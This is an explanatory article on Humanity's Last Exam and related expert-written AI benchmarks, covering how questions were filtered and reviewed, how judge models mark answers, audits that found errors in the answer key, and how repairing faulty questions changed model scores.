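# Measuring frontier AI with expert-level exams: Humanity's Last Exam, record scores and multi-model systems

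## How Humanity's Last Exam and similar expert-written tests are made and scored

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 public exam questions for testing large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research group in San Francisco, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. Nearly 1,000 people wrote the questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. CAIS and Scale AI released the exam in early 2025. They and a consortium of the question writers later described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026).

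Researchers call this kind of test a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Exam-style benchmarks use only questions with short, definite answers, because software can mark thousands of them cheaply. They therefore exclude essays, proofs and anything else that a person would have to read and judge.

### The exams that came before

For several years the standard exam was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks, now the executive director of CAIS, and his colleagues published in 2021. It covers a broad range of academic subjects, and early models did no better on it than random guessing. CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* noted that by September 2024 a new OpenAI model was performing near the ceiling. Once several models score above 90%, their scores differ by only a few questions, and the test can no longer rank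 them.

GPQA, a graduate-level test designed to be hard to answer by searching the web, stayed difficult for models a little longer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, reports in its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* that on the hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond, experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts only 34% even with web access. Models have since caught up with the experts there too. According to the organisers' own leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, neither test is a strong signal of progress any longer. In Scale AI's launch announcement, Hendrycks recalled a similar rise on MATH, his set of competition problems, where the best model scored under 10% in 2021 and scores passed 90% three years later.

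### From submission to exam question

One published sample question comes from ecology. Hummingbirds have a small oval bone on each side of the tail, embedded in the sheet of tendon where one of the tail muscles attaches. The model has to give the number of paired tendons this bone supports. Someone without training in bird anatomy would struggle even to understand the question.

In the call for questions, which Scale AI (2024) also published on 16 September 2024, the organisers sought writers at PhD-student level or above, or with at least five years in a technical job, because undergraduates' questions had tended to be too easy in trial runs. Their rule of thumb was that if a randomly chosen undergraduate can understand a question, a leading model can probably answer it. Each question had to be the writer's own work, with an answer that other experts in the field would accept and that nobody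 could find with a quick search. The organisers refused material on weapons.

Question writers entered each question and its answer on a website, along with the subject, their name and institution, and a "rationale", a written solution detailed enough for someone else to follow. One contributor, who submitted two materials science questions, recalls in *Some Notes on Humanity's Last Exam* that the form required at least about five answer options and set no upper limit. From a pool of $500,000, the organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the resulting paper, and those with more accepted questions were listed higher.

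Before human review, the site tested each question on a group of leading models. For questions with an image, these were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. If a question called for a free-form answer, every model had to get it wrong. On multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, since a model guessing among five options will be right a fifth of the time. This difficulty filter shaped HLE more than any other step. The site logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through, fewer than one in five. The filter can also let through questions where the writer's own answer is wrong, because it then marks a model's correct answer as wrong.

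A question can also stump a model without testing any advanced knowledge, so two rounds of human review followed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the longer preprint version of the *Nature* article, includes the reviewers' instructions. In the first round, people with a graduate degree in the field scored each question from 0 ("discard") to 5 ("top-notch") and sent comments to the writer, who could revise it. Each question received one to three of these reviews. The organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes. They asked reviewers to check that the answer made sense, but excused them if they lacked the background or if solving the problem would take more than five minutes. A reviewer could therefore have checked that the hummingbird question was precise, difficult and within the rules, and passed it without working out how many tendons there are.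 Most questions could have been released without anyone but the writer working out the answer.

In the second round, the organisers and the most thorough reviewers from the first round scored the questions on a new scale, where 5 meant fit for inclusion and 6 meant among the best in its category. They gave lower marks to questions that were hard only because of a long calculation, since the models being tested had no calculator.

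Reviewers cut the 13,000 questions to about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers picked a public set and a private one. The public set had 3,000 questions at launch, according to Scale AI, and 2,700 before the final clean-up, according to Scale Labs. The clean-up ended on 3 April 2025 and left the present 2,500. During it, the organisers paid the public for reports of serious errors. They also compared models with and without a search engine. If a model answered a question correctly with search and the same kind of model failed without it, a person examined the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find online. Some replacements came from a backup pool. Errors remained in the answer key, and the organisers estimate that experts dispute 15.4% of the public answers.

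The private questions are meant to catch models that have memorised the public ones, but Scale Labs does not publish scores on the private set. In September 2026 CAIS updated HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that it corrects continually, and replaced some of the easier questions with harder ones from the private set. Artificial Analysis' methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original HLE as a legacy test. The firm instead uses HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Scores on the original HLE, HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond are not interchangeable.

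### What the questions cover

Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, physics for 9%, the humanities and social sciences for 9%, chemistry for 7% and engineering for 4%. The remaining 9% covers other subjects. The question writers chose their own subject labels, and common ones include chess, musicology, poetry and classical ballet. One sample question, from classics, shows the inscription on a Roman-era tombstone, and the model must translate its Palmyrene script. Another, from linguistics, gives a verse of the Psalms in Hebrew, and the model must list every syllable that ends in a consonant sound according to recent research on a medieval tradition of pronunciation.

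About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with five or more options. The rest need an exact answer such as a number, a name or a formula. Around 14% include an image that the model has to interpret.

The overall score is the percentage of all questions answered correctly, so subjects with more questions count for more. A model that improves by ten percentage points in mathematics gains about four points overall, while the same improvement in chemistry adds 0.7. OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the models tested at launch, scored 18.6% in mathematics and 5.2% in the humanities on the text-only questions, and its headline score was 13.4%.

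### How the marking works

The model receives each question with an instruction to give an explanation, an answer, and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, the judge, then sees the question, the reply and the reference answer, and decides whether the reply matches the reference. For the published scores, the organisers used o3-mini as the judge and instructed it not to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the reference.

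A simple comparison of text would not do, because two correct answers can look quite different. In the example that Phan and colleagues give, the key and the model's reply were the left and right sides of this equation:

$$\frac{\cos(\pi/n)}{2\,(1+\cos(\pi/n))} \;=\; \frac{\cot(\pi/n)}{2\cot(\pi/2n)}$$

The judge used a half-angle identity to show that the two are equal, and marked the reply correct. Other replies are harder to grade, such as a number that is right to two decimal places when the key has three. Scale Labs warns that a different judge or prompt can shift scores slightly, so it wants testers to publish which judge and prompt they used. A judge that follows its instructions will also grade against the key even where the key is wrong.

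The usual measure of accuracy is pass@1, the share of questions that a model answers correctly when it makes one attempt at each. Allowing more attempts can raise the number of questions solved considerably. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026) describes 100 research-level mathematics questions with known answers, which 49 mathematicians compiled in April and May 2026, most of them at a three-day workshop. After five leading models had made one attempt each, 41 questions remained unsolved. Twenty runs each by three of those models reduced the number to 16, and a final three runs with two models that think for longer reduced it to 2. A question counted as solved if any model answered it correctly in any run, so the result is not a pass@1 score of 98%. Even in the first stage, the 59 solved questions combine the answers of five models, and a single model making one attempt at each question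 would have solved at most that many and probably fewer.

Pass@1 can also overstate how reliable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of tasks that people find easy, groups its prompts into families of four close variants. The five best models had pass@1 scores of 96% to 98%, but they averaged 85.8% when success meant getting the whole family right consistently.

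The confidence figure in each reply feeds the second measure, calibration error, which is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it gives a confidence of 90% and gets 6 right, which is 10%, so the gap is 80 points. On the other 40 it gives 50% and gets 8 right, or 20%, and the gap is 30 points. HLE's version takes the root mean square, which means squaring the gaps, averaging them by the number of questions in each group and taking the square root:

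$$\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.80^2 + 0.4 \times 0.30^2} \approx 0.65$$

The calibration error is about 65%. An ordinary average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy would have been 60%, but squaring the gaps gives extra weight to the worst overconfidence. A model that answered almost every question wrong could still have a calibration error near zero if it also reported confidence near zero. If a reply contains no confidence figure, the judge records 100%, which counts against models that ignore the instruction to give one.

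### Models, systems, tools and effort

A score applies to a particular run of the test, and four terms describe most of what can vary between runs. A single model is one trained network that answers alone. A multi-model system is software that sends a question to two or more different models and produces one answer. Tools are outside programs that a model can use while answering, mainly web search and code execution. An effort setting controls how much reasoning text a model may generate before it answers.

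In the *Nature* article, CAIS and Scale AI grouped the replies of six reasoning models by length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling in length until about 16,000 tokens, then fell. The organisers conclude that a larger reasoning budget is not always best. That may be so, but they grouped the replies after the fact, and the longest replies could be to the questions that the models can't answer.

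Leaderboards handle these conditions differently. Artificial Analysis gives each effort setting its own row, and in August 2026 it listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 54.9% at maximum effort and 54.4% one step below. It also leaves out the image questions, so its scores cover 2,158 questions, while those from Scale Labs cover all 2,500. The top row on Artificial Analysis at the time, at 55.5%, was Claude Fable 5 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a fallback, a combination that is hard to call a single model.

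### Launch scores and what the filter did to them

The first scores were very low. The figures below come from Phan and colleagues. The last column marks the models that the organisers used in the difficulty filter.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | In the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 | 87 | no |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 | yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 | yes |
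| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6 | 82 | no |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | 8.5 | 73 | no |
| o3-mini, high effort (text only) | 13.4 | 80 | no |

GPT-4o's score of 2.7% understates its expert knowledge, because the organisers had removed almost every question it could answer before they tested it. For example, suppose experts write 100 questions, and a model always gets 20 right, gets another 20 right half the time, and never gets the other 60 right. It would score about 30% on the full set. The organisers then give the model one try at each question and remove those it gets right. This removes all 20 of the first group and about 10 of the second, leaving about 70 questions. On the finished exam, the model can get marks only on the 10 or so questions left from the second group. It gets about 5 of those right, so it scores about 7%.

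The real filter worked on the same principle, with up to six models at once. In most of the 70,000 logged attempts, at least one model answered correctly, though some attempts were presumably rewordings of the same question, so the count is rough. CAIS and Scale AI write that the low scores are "partially by design" and attribute the few correct answers to noise, since a model can miss a question one day and answer it correctly the next. They also caution that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

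The filter cannot fully explain the low scores, however. Grok 2 was not used in the filter and still scored only 3.0%, although some of the filter's effect may have carried over to it, because models of the same generation learn from much the same text and probably fail on many of the same questions. The highest-scoring model not used in the filter, o3-mini, reached only 13.4%. Some of the tested versions were also too new to have screened most of the questions. The organisers scored the release of o1 from 17 December 2024, more than six weeks after the deadline in the call. The questions were hard for the models of early 2025, but the launch scores cannot be used to measure the gap between those models and experts, because nobody scored the models on the questions that the filter removed.

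The best model on the Scale Labs leaderboard now scores 54.8%. Models built after the launch weren't used to filter the questions, so a small part of the rise from single-digit scores comes from the filter no longer lowering the results. Judging by the launch scores of models that weren't used in the filter, this accounts for a few points, perhaps ten at most, and something else must explain the rest. Phan and colleagues expected scores to rise quickly and thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

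### What the organisers claim for a high score

According to the *Nature* article, a high score on HLE would show that a model can match experts on questions with definite, checkable answers and that it knows the latest science. Such a score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence", which usually means a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. This is because every HLE question has a known answer, and someone else has already found a problem worth posing and stated it precisely. The organisers contrast such questions with open-ended research and creative problem-solving, which the exam leaves out, and they acknowledge that it leans towards mathematics and the sciences.

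The project's descriptions of HLE have become more modest over time. The 2024 call for questions presented it as a test of how far AI systems are "from the human intelligence frontier". The preprint called it "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The *Nature* article calls it "an expert-level closed-ended academic benchmark" and uses only the initials after giving the full name once.

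## Expert checks of the answer key

An HLE score is the share of a model's answers that match the answer key, so it can measure expertise only where the key is right. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an outside check of part of the key. HLE's organisers checked samples of the key before the release and in reply to FutureHouse. The error rates found range from 15% to 29%, and much of the difference comes from how each group counted errors.

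### The FutureHouse audit

FutureHouse examined the 321 chemistry and biology questions that have no image. As Ríos explains in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the researchers used their own search agent, Crow, and independent experts to compare the official answers with peer-reviewed papers. They found that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers, or about 93, conflicted directly with published evidence. The literature supported about half, and for the remaining fifth the verdict depended on interpretation.

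The 3.7-point margin is a 95% confidence interval, which does not account for any consistent bias in how Crow or the experts read the papers. FutureHouse also had some stake in the result, since it noticed the errors while testing its own agents on the exam. But it cited the papers behind its objections to individual questions, so other chemists and biologists can check them.

One of the disputed questions asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The key gives oganesson, element 118, at the bottom of the noble-gas column of the periodic table. Physicists first made it in 2002, which is presumably why the question names that year. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed and that nobody has measured its properties. Theory predicts that it would be a solid, and some chemists argue that it would be too reactive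 to count as noble. Published figures for the noble gases on Earth, including some from 2002, omit it. A model that answered radon, the rarest noble gas in nature, would get no credit. The key is defensible if "noble gas" means any element in that column, but an expert can't know that the question's writer meant this. FutureHouse added that the question is trivia and has little to do with PhD-level research.

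In another case the key seems plainly wrong. The question asks how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment. The key's answer is one hour, citing United States Pharmacopeia standards. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the one-hour limit as applying only to single-dose vials, so that staff must use an opened ampoule immediately. FutureHouse suspects that the error came from a presentation slide, posted on a California government website, that can give the impression that the limit also covers ampoules.

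FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. It contains 149 questions, fewer than half of the 321.

### The organisers' own checks

The organisers' whole-exam estimate of 15.4% comes from two rounds of audits before the release. They recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of questions in full, which the original reviewers did not have to do. Whenever an auditor flagged an error, the auditor, the organisers and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. In the first round, they found common warning signs, such as open-ended wording, answers that depended on rounding, and writers with a low acceptance rate. The organisers removed or revised other questions with similar problems, then audited a fresh sample to get the final estimate.

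*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports 200 questions in each sample, while Phan and colleagues report 300. Neither number can produce exactly 15.4%, so the organisers must have adjusted the figure or left some questions out. With a random sample of 200, the 95% margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. The label "expert disagreement rate" also overstates the expertise of the auditors, who were students and could have missed errors that a specialist would notice or disputed answers that a specialist would accept.

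After FutureHouse published its audit, the organisers arranged another review of biology, chemistry and health questions. This time several experts looked at each question and its author could reply. The organisers put the disagreement rate at about 18%, or 25% if they counted every question that even one expert disputed.

### Why the figures differ

The choice of subject explains little of the gap between the two error estimates, because the organisers' own rate for chemistry and biology is 18%, compared with FutureHouse's 29%. FutureHouse's 321 questions make up 13% of the exam. If FutureHouse is right about them and the organisers are right about everything else, the error rate for the whole exam rises by only about 1.4 points, to roughly 17%. The audit therefore casts serious doubt on HLE's chemistry and biology scores, but it can't show that 30% of the whole exam is wrong.

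The counting rule matters more. FutureHouse's 29% is 11 points above the organisers' 18%, but the gap shrinks to four points if a single objection is enough to count an answer as wrong. Those four points could easily be chance, so the two groups nearly agree under comparable rules, despite their opposite interests.

Both rules have weaknesses. Suppose that three experts check a question with a correct key, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly disputing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

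$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%,$$

so counting single objections would condemn one good question in seven. The organisers report several cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the matter, and that the others had missed. But discussion until everyone agrees has a bias of its own, because the author knows the question best and wants it to survive. For this part of the exam, the checks support a range of about 18% to 29% and nothing much narrower.

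The two groups also defined a bad question differently. FutureHouse counted an answer as bad if published evidence contradicted it, while the organisers counted answers that reviewers still disputed after hearing the author's case. The Stanford AI Lab distinguishes between ambiguous questions, incorrect keys, and grading faults, such as software that rejects "$4.00" because the key is "4". FutureHouse's definition applies whichever of these is the cause. The ampoule question has an incorrect key if FutureHouse is right, and the oganesson question is better described as ambiguous.

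One question asks what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, and the keyed answer is nectar. FutureHouse could find no record of this, and a study of the stomachs of snakeflies and related insects had found aphids and sometimes pollen, but no nectar. The question writer's rationale relied partly on elimination, since several of the other options name species found only in New Zealand, where there are no snakeflies. That leaves nectar and fungus, and nectar is the better guess. In their reply to outside critics, the organisers explain that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, and that reviewers went wrong by looking for a source that proved the answer. The snakefly question may be acceptable by that standard, but a best guess hardly meets the organisers' instruction to their own reviewers that every question should have "an objectively correct, univocal answer".

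Some answers can't be verified by a literature search, because the organisers accepted questions based on unpublished research, including results that contributors had seen in their own experiments. If such an answer conflicts with the literature, the contributor may know something not yet published or have made a mistake in the lab. Neither an outside expert nor a model taking the exam can tell which.

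### How the difficulty filter collects wrong keys

The difficulty filter could not distinguish a model's mistake from an error in the key. A question with a correct key passed only if the models failed to find the answer, but one with a wrong key passed even if they answered correctly. It failed only if a model happened to make the same mistake as the writer.

The effect can be large even if the writers are careful. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 logged submissions had wrong keys and that all of them passed. That makes 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that went on to human review:

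$$\frac{0.05 \times 70{,}000}{13{,}000} = \frac{3{,}500}{13{,}000} \approx 27\%$$

The other 9,500 questions came from 66,500 submissions with correct keys, only 14% of which passed. A question with a wrong key would have been seven times as likely to pass.

The 5% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the error rate among the submissions. Some wrong keys would also fail the filter, because models learn common misconceptions from the same books and websites as people do, and can pick the keyed option on a multiple-choice question by luck. If a fifth of the wrong keys failed, the rest would make up 22% of the 13,000 accepted questions. For wrong keys to make up 15.4%, the writers would have needed to make mistakes in fewer than 3% of their submissions, which would be a good record for difficult questions whose answers no second person had checked.

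The 70,000 attempts also include rewordings, which probably made matters worse. A writer whose question was too easy could change it and try again, with prize money and co-authorship as the reward for success. The writer could defeat a model by making the problem deeper, or by making the wording so tricky that the expected answer no longer followed from it, and the website's test did not distinguish between the two. FutureHouse blames this incentive for what it calls "gotcha" questions, which it believes confused even their writers and reviewers.

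The problem grows as models improve. Suppose organisers ran the same filter with stronger models, and only 5% of the submissions with correct keys got through instead of 14%. Another 70,000 submissions would yield 3,325 questions with correct keys and the same 3,500 with wrong ones. More than half of the questions sent to reviewers would then have wrong keys, even though the writers had been just as careful as before.

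### How much review could remove

With 3,500 faulty questions and 9,500 sound ones, reviewers would have started with about 37 faulty questions for every 100 sound ones. The organisers' final estimate that 15.4% of questions were faulty corresponds to 18 per 100. On these assumptions, a faulty question was about half as likely as a sound one to survive from the filter to the final audit. To bring the faulty share back to the writers' original 5%, a faulty question would have had to be only a seventh as likely to survive.

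A halving is about as much as one could expect from reviews of three to five minutes. Reviewers could mark a question "unsure" if they doubted the answer, and some wrong answers would have had obviously bad rationales. But reviewers read the writer's solution instead of working out their own, and a fluent solution is easy to accept. In psychology and philosophy, they usually checked that the rationale cited a book, a paper or a standard theory. A citation is weak protection against error. The rationale for the ampoule question, for example, cited the right standard but apparently misread it. The instructions also asked reviewers to confirm that the model's answer differed from the key, since the automatic comparison sometimes failed. That would catch a grading fault, but a question with a wrong key would easily pass.

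The models' own answers could have helped find errors in the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from three companies. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. The models that screened HLE in 2024 were much weaker and the questions were harder, so those models would also have agreed on many wrong answers. Even so, when several models independently give the same answer and it differs from the key, the question deserves more than five minutes of review.

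### Error rates in other expert-written tests

The *Nature* article describes a 15.4% disagreement rate as similar to those of other well-known benchmarks. The four it cites are collections of search queries, questions about photographs, conversations about short passages, and pairs of everyday sentences. People disagree about such material because ordinary language is imprecise. HLE's questions are supposed to have one answer that experts accept, so other expert-written exams are a fairer comparison.

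GPQA, a graduate-level science test, is a good example because its creators measured expert agreement directly. One of them explains on a New York University blog that experts answered each other's questions and matched the writer's answer 65% of the time, which left up to 35% of the questions in doubt. In a quarter of the mismatches, the expert then admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to 74%, so up to 26% of the questions that GPQA collected may have been faulty. The post's author argues that a benchmark with many mistakes can still be useful if its users know roughly how many there are.

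GPQA's 26% is higher than HLE's 15.4%, but it describes the raw collection, before any selection, and it also counts experts who didn't know the answer. GPQA Diamond, the 198-question version that most testers use, includes a question only if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. HLE had no such rule. The expert score of 65% that often appears beside Diamond results is for the full collection. LabIndex, a site that lists benchmark results, gives 81.3% for Diamond.

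Some faulty questions probably remain in Diamond. LabIndex reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that about 8% of the questions, or some 16, may be invalid. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page gives the best model 95.45%, or 189 out of 198. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, that model gave the keyed answer to at least seven of the invalid questions. This can happen because a random guess among four options matches the key a quarter of the time, and because some flaws leave the intended answer recognisable. The NYU post describes a physics question with incorrect wording and a wrong coefficient, where a physicist could still identify the intended answer. Most HLE questions aren't multiple choice, so a model is less likely to match a faulty key there.

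Checks like GPQA's would have been affordable for HLE's public questions. GPQA's creators paid experts nearly $100 an hour and budgeted about 15 minutes for each of two expert checks per question. At those rates, checking HLE's 2,500 public questions twice would have taken 1,250 hours and cost about $125,000, a quarter of what the organisers set aside for prizes. HLE's questions would probably have taken longer to check, and the right experts are hard to recruit at any price. Checking all 13,000 questions that passed the filter would have cost about $650,000, more than the whole prize fund.

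FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, shows that early estimates of error rates can be far too low, even for problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*, the original estimate was 7% to 10%. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share of problems with errors at 42%. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of 350 originally. Some of the corrections may have been minor, so 42% isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures.

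This matters for HLE because mathematics is its largest subject, and FutureHouse checked none of it. The organisers' estimate covers mathematics only through the questions that fell into their samples. A random sample of 200 would include about 80 mathematics questions.

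## What happens to scores when faulty questions are repaired

A model that knew the right answer to every HLE question would still lose marks wherever the key is wrong. The highest score that such a perfect answerer could expect is the noise ceiling. If a share $e$ of the keys is wrong, and the perfect answerer matches a wrong key with probability $m$, the ceiling is

$$(1 - e) + e\,m$$

The first term covers the questions with correct answer keys, all of which the perfect answerer gets right. The second covers the questions where it matches a wrong key anyway, for instance because it can tell what the writer had in mind. If 15% of the keys are wrong, which is close to the organisers' own estimate, and the perfect answerer matches none of them, the ceiling is 85%.

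Similar arithmetic gives a model's accuracy on the sound questions. Suppose a model scores 61.4%. If it never matches a wrong key, all its marks come from the 85% of questions with sound keys, and its accuracy on those is

$$\frac{61.4}{85} \approx 72\%$$

The same calculation raises the top score on the Scale Labs leaderboard from 54.8% to about 64%. If the first model did match a fifth of the wrong answer keys, three of its 61.4 points would come from those matches, and its accuracy on the sound questions would be 69%.

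Saying that the model would score 72% on a fully repaired exam also assumes that the faulty questions, once repaired, would be as hard as the rest. There is good reason to doubt this, because the difficulty filter let questions with wrong keys through even if they were easy. Testing the assumption requires repairing the questions and running the models again.

### The HLE-Verified project

In February 2026, a team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models, repaired faulty questions from the exam (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). For each of the 2,500 public questions, the team separately judged the question itself, the keyed answer and the writer's rationale.

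In the first stage, outside experts marked each part as valid or not. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and software compared their answers with the key. In-house experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and passed a question only if its wording and key both seemed sound. They passed 668 questions, or 27% of the exam.

The second stage covered questions that looked faulty but fixable. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, models suggested others and checked the results, and in-house experts decided on the final version. Each repair had to preserve what the question was meant to test and change as little of it as possible. This produced 1,143 revised questions, or 46% of the exam. The team labelled the remaining 689 uncertain and kept them in the release, each with a note on the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

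These counts do not mean that 73% of HLE is wrong. Many of the revised questions already had a correct answer key and needed changes only to the rationale, which does not affect scores because the judge model is not given it. Questions marked "uncertain" are not necessarily faulty either. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology/medicine and computer science, where experts can usually settle whether an answer is right. Engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the "other" category make up 22% of HLE and probably account for much of the uncertain set.

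### The kinds of fault

The most common faults in the wording varied by subject, but in every subject the most common fault in the answer key was a plainly wrong answer, rather than an incomplete, vague or badly formatted one. The percentages below are shares of the faults that Zhai and colleagues recorded in the same part of the revised questions (wording or answer key), not shares of all questions.

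| Subject | Commonest fault in the question | Wrong answers as a share of faults in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Garbled notation or terms (40%) | 89% |
| Physics | Ambiguous or contradictory wording (57%) | 80% |
| Chemistry | Garbled notation or terms (57%) | 71% |
| Biology and medicine | False factual premise (33%) | 97% |
| Computer science | Garbled notation or terms (95%) | 78% |

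Reviewers judged the keyed answer to be wrong for 37% of the mathematics questions that failed the first stage, and for 38% of those in biology and medicine. They were more often undecided in physics, where they accepted the wording of only 30% of the questions that failed the first stage and marked most of the others as uncertain.

Some of the repairs are easy to check. One mathematics question asks for the dimension of a space of differential forms on $n$-dimensional projective space, and the original formula failed when the reviewers worked out small cases. A standard result, the Euler sequence, gives the dimension as a difference between two simpler ones:

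$$(n+1)^2 - \frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2} = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

The right-hand side is the repaired key. In a chemistry question, the stated masses of a protein and a lipid did not add up to the mass of the complex they were supposed to form, so no answer could fit. A medical question asked about damage causing a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original answer was the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem, and the repaired answer is the midbrain, where the nerve begins.

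Another repair is harder to judge. It concerns speculative decoding, a way of making a language model generate text faster. A cheap "draft" model proposes the next few tokens, and the full "target" model checks them all at once. If the draft model gave a token $t$ the probability $P_{\text{draft}}(t)$ and the target model gives it $P_{\text{target}}(t)$, the system accepts the token with probability

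$$\min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}(t)}{P_{\text{draft}}(t)}\right)$$

The question is what acceptance rate to expect in a sanity check where the same model serves as both draft and target. The repaired answer is that the system accepts every token, because the draft and target probabilities are equal and their ratio is 1. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips use one routine to process a single token and another to process a batch, and the two round numbers slightly differently. If the draft run gave a token a probability of 0.5001 and the target run gave it 0.4999, the system would accept it 99.96% of the time.

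Zhai and colleagues classify the original key as incorrect because it confuses the algorithm with the hardware. An engineer who has run this check could reasonably disagree. The question's writer seems to have wanted the hardware detail that the repair removes, so the new version probably no longer tests what the old one did. The question was ambiguous, and the repair resolved it in favour of the textbook answer, which a model is more likely to give.

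### How much the scores rose

The team tested models on the text-only questions with HLE's official prompt and averaged five runs. The paper lists eight models and gives full results for seven. The middle columns cover questions whose wording or answer key changed, but not those where only the rationale changed. The last column gives an approximate score on all the other questions, calculated from the rest of the table. All figures are percentages.

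| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 | 35 |
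| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 | 33 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 | 24 |

Repairing the faulty questions raised every model's score substantially but made little difference to how the models compare. Scores rose by about 8 to 11.5 points on the whole exam and by 30 to 40 on the changed questions. The order of the models on the whole exam stayed the same, apart from a tie in the original scores. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from second to third, but the gaps between the top models there are only a few points and could be due to chance.

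The paper has some small inconsistencies that don't change the overall pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2's gain is 10.8 points in the text but 11.5 in the table. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking have identical original scores in both columns, to two decimal places, which would be a strange coincidence over five runs. The gains in the text imply that the two models started from slightly different scores, so one row probably contains a copying error.

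The size of the changed group follows from the gains. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the changed questions and 7.8 on the whole exam, so the changed questions must make up

$$\frac{7.8}{29.9} \approx 26\%$$

of the text-only exam. Four of the other models give the same figure. Artificial Analysis counts 2,158 text-only questions, which makes the changed group about 560.

The 26% figure is far above the organisers' estimate of 15.4%, but it includes questions whose original keys were usable, because some changes only tidied up the notation. The models' scores can be used to estimate how many. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 50% of the changed questions correctly after the repairs and had matched the original key on 20%, which suggests that about two-fifths of the original keys were usable. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that gives the lowest figure, suggests a sixth. Between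 16% and 22% of the text-only exam would then have had an unusable key, and the noise ceiling would be between 78% and 84%, or lower if some of the uncertain questions are also faulty. This estimate is rough, since a model may also match a wrong key because it has memorised it, but it is close to the organisers' figures.

### Why the repaired questions look easy

All seven models did better on the repaired questions than on the untouched ones, and the weaker models did so by a wide margin. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the repaired questions and about 24% on the untouched ones. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 24 points on the untouched questions and nine on the repaired ones.

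The uncertain questions explain some, but not all, of Grok's lower accuracy on the untouched questions. They make up about 37% of the untouched set, and some of them must have wrong answer keys. But even if Grok got all of them wrong, its accuracy on the rest of the set would be about 38%, still below its 43% on the repaired questions.

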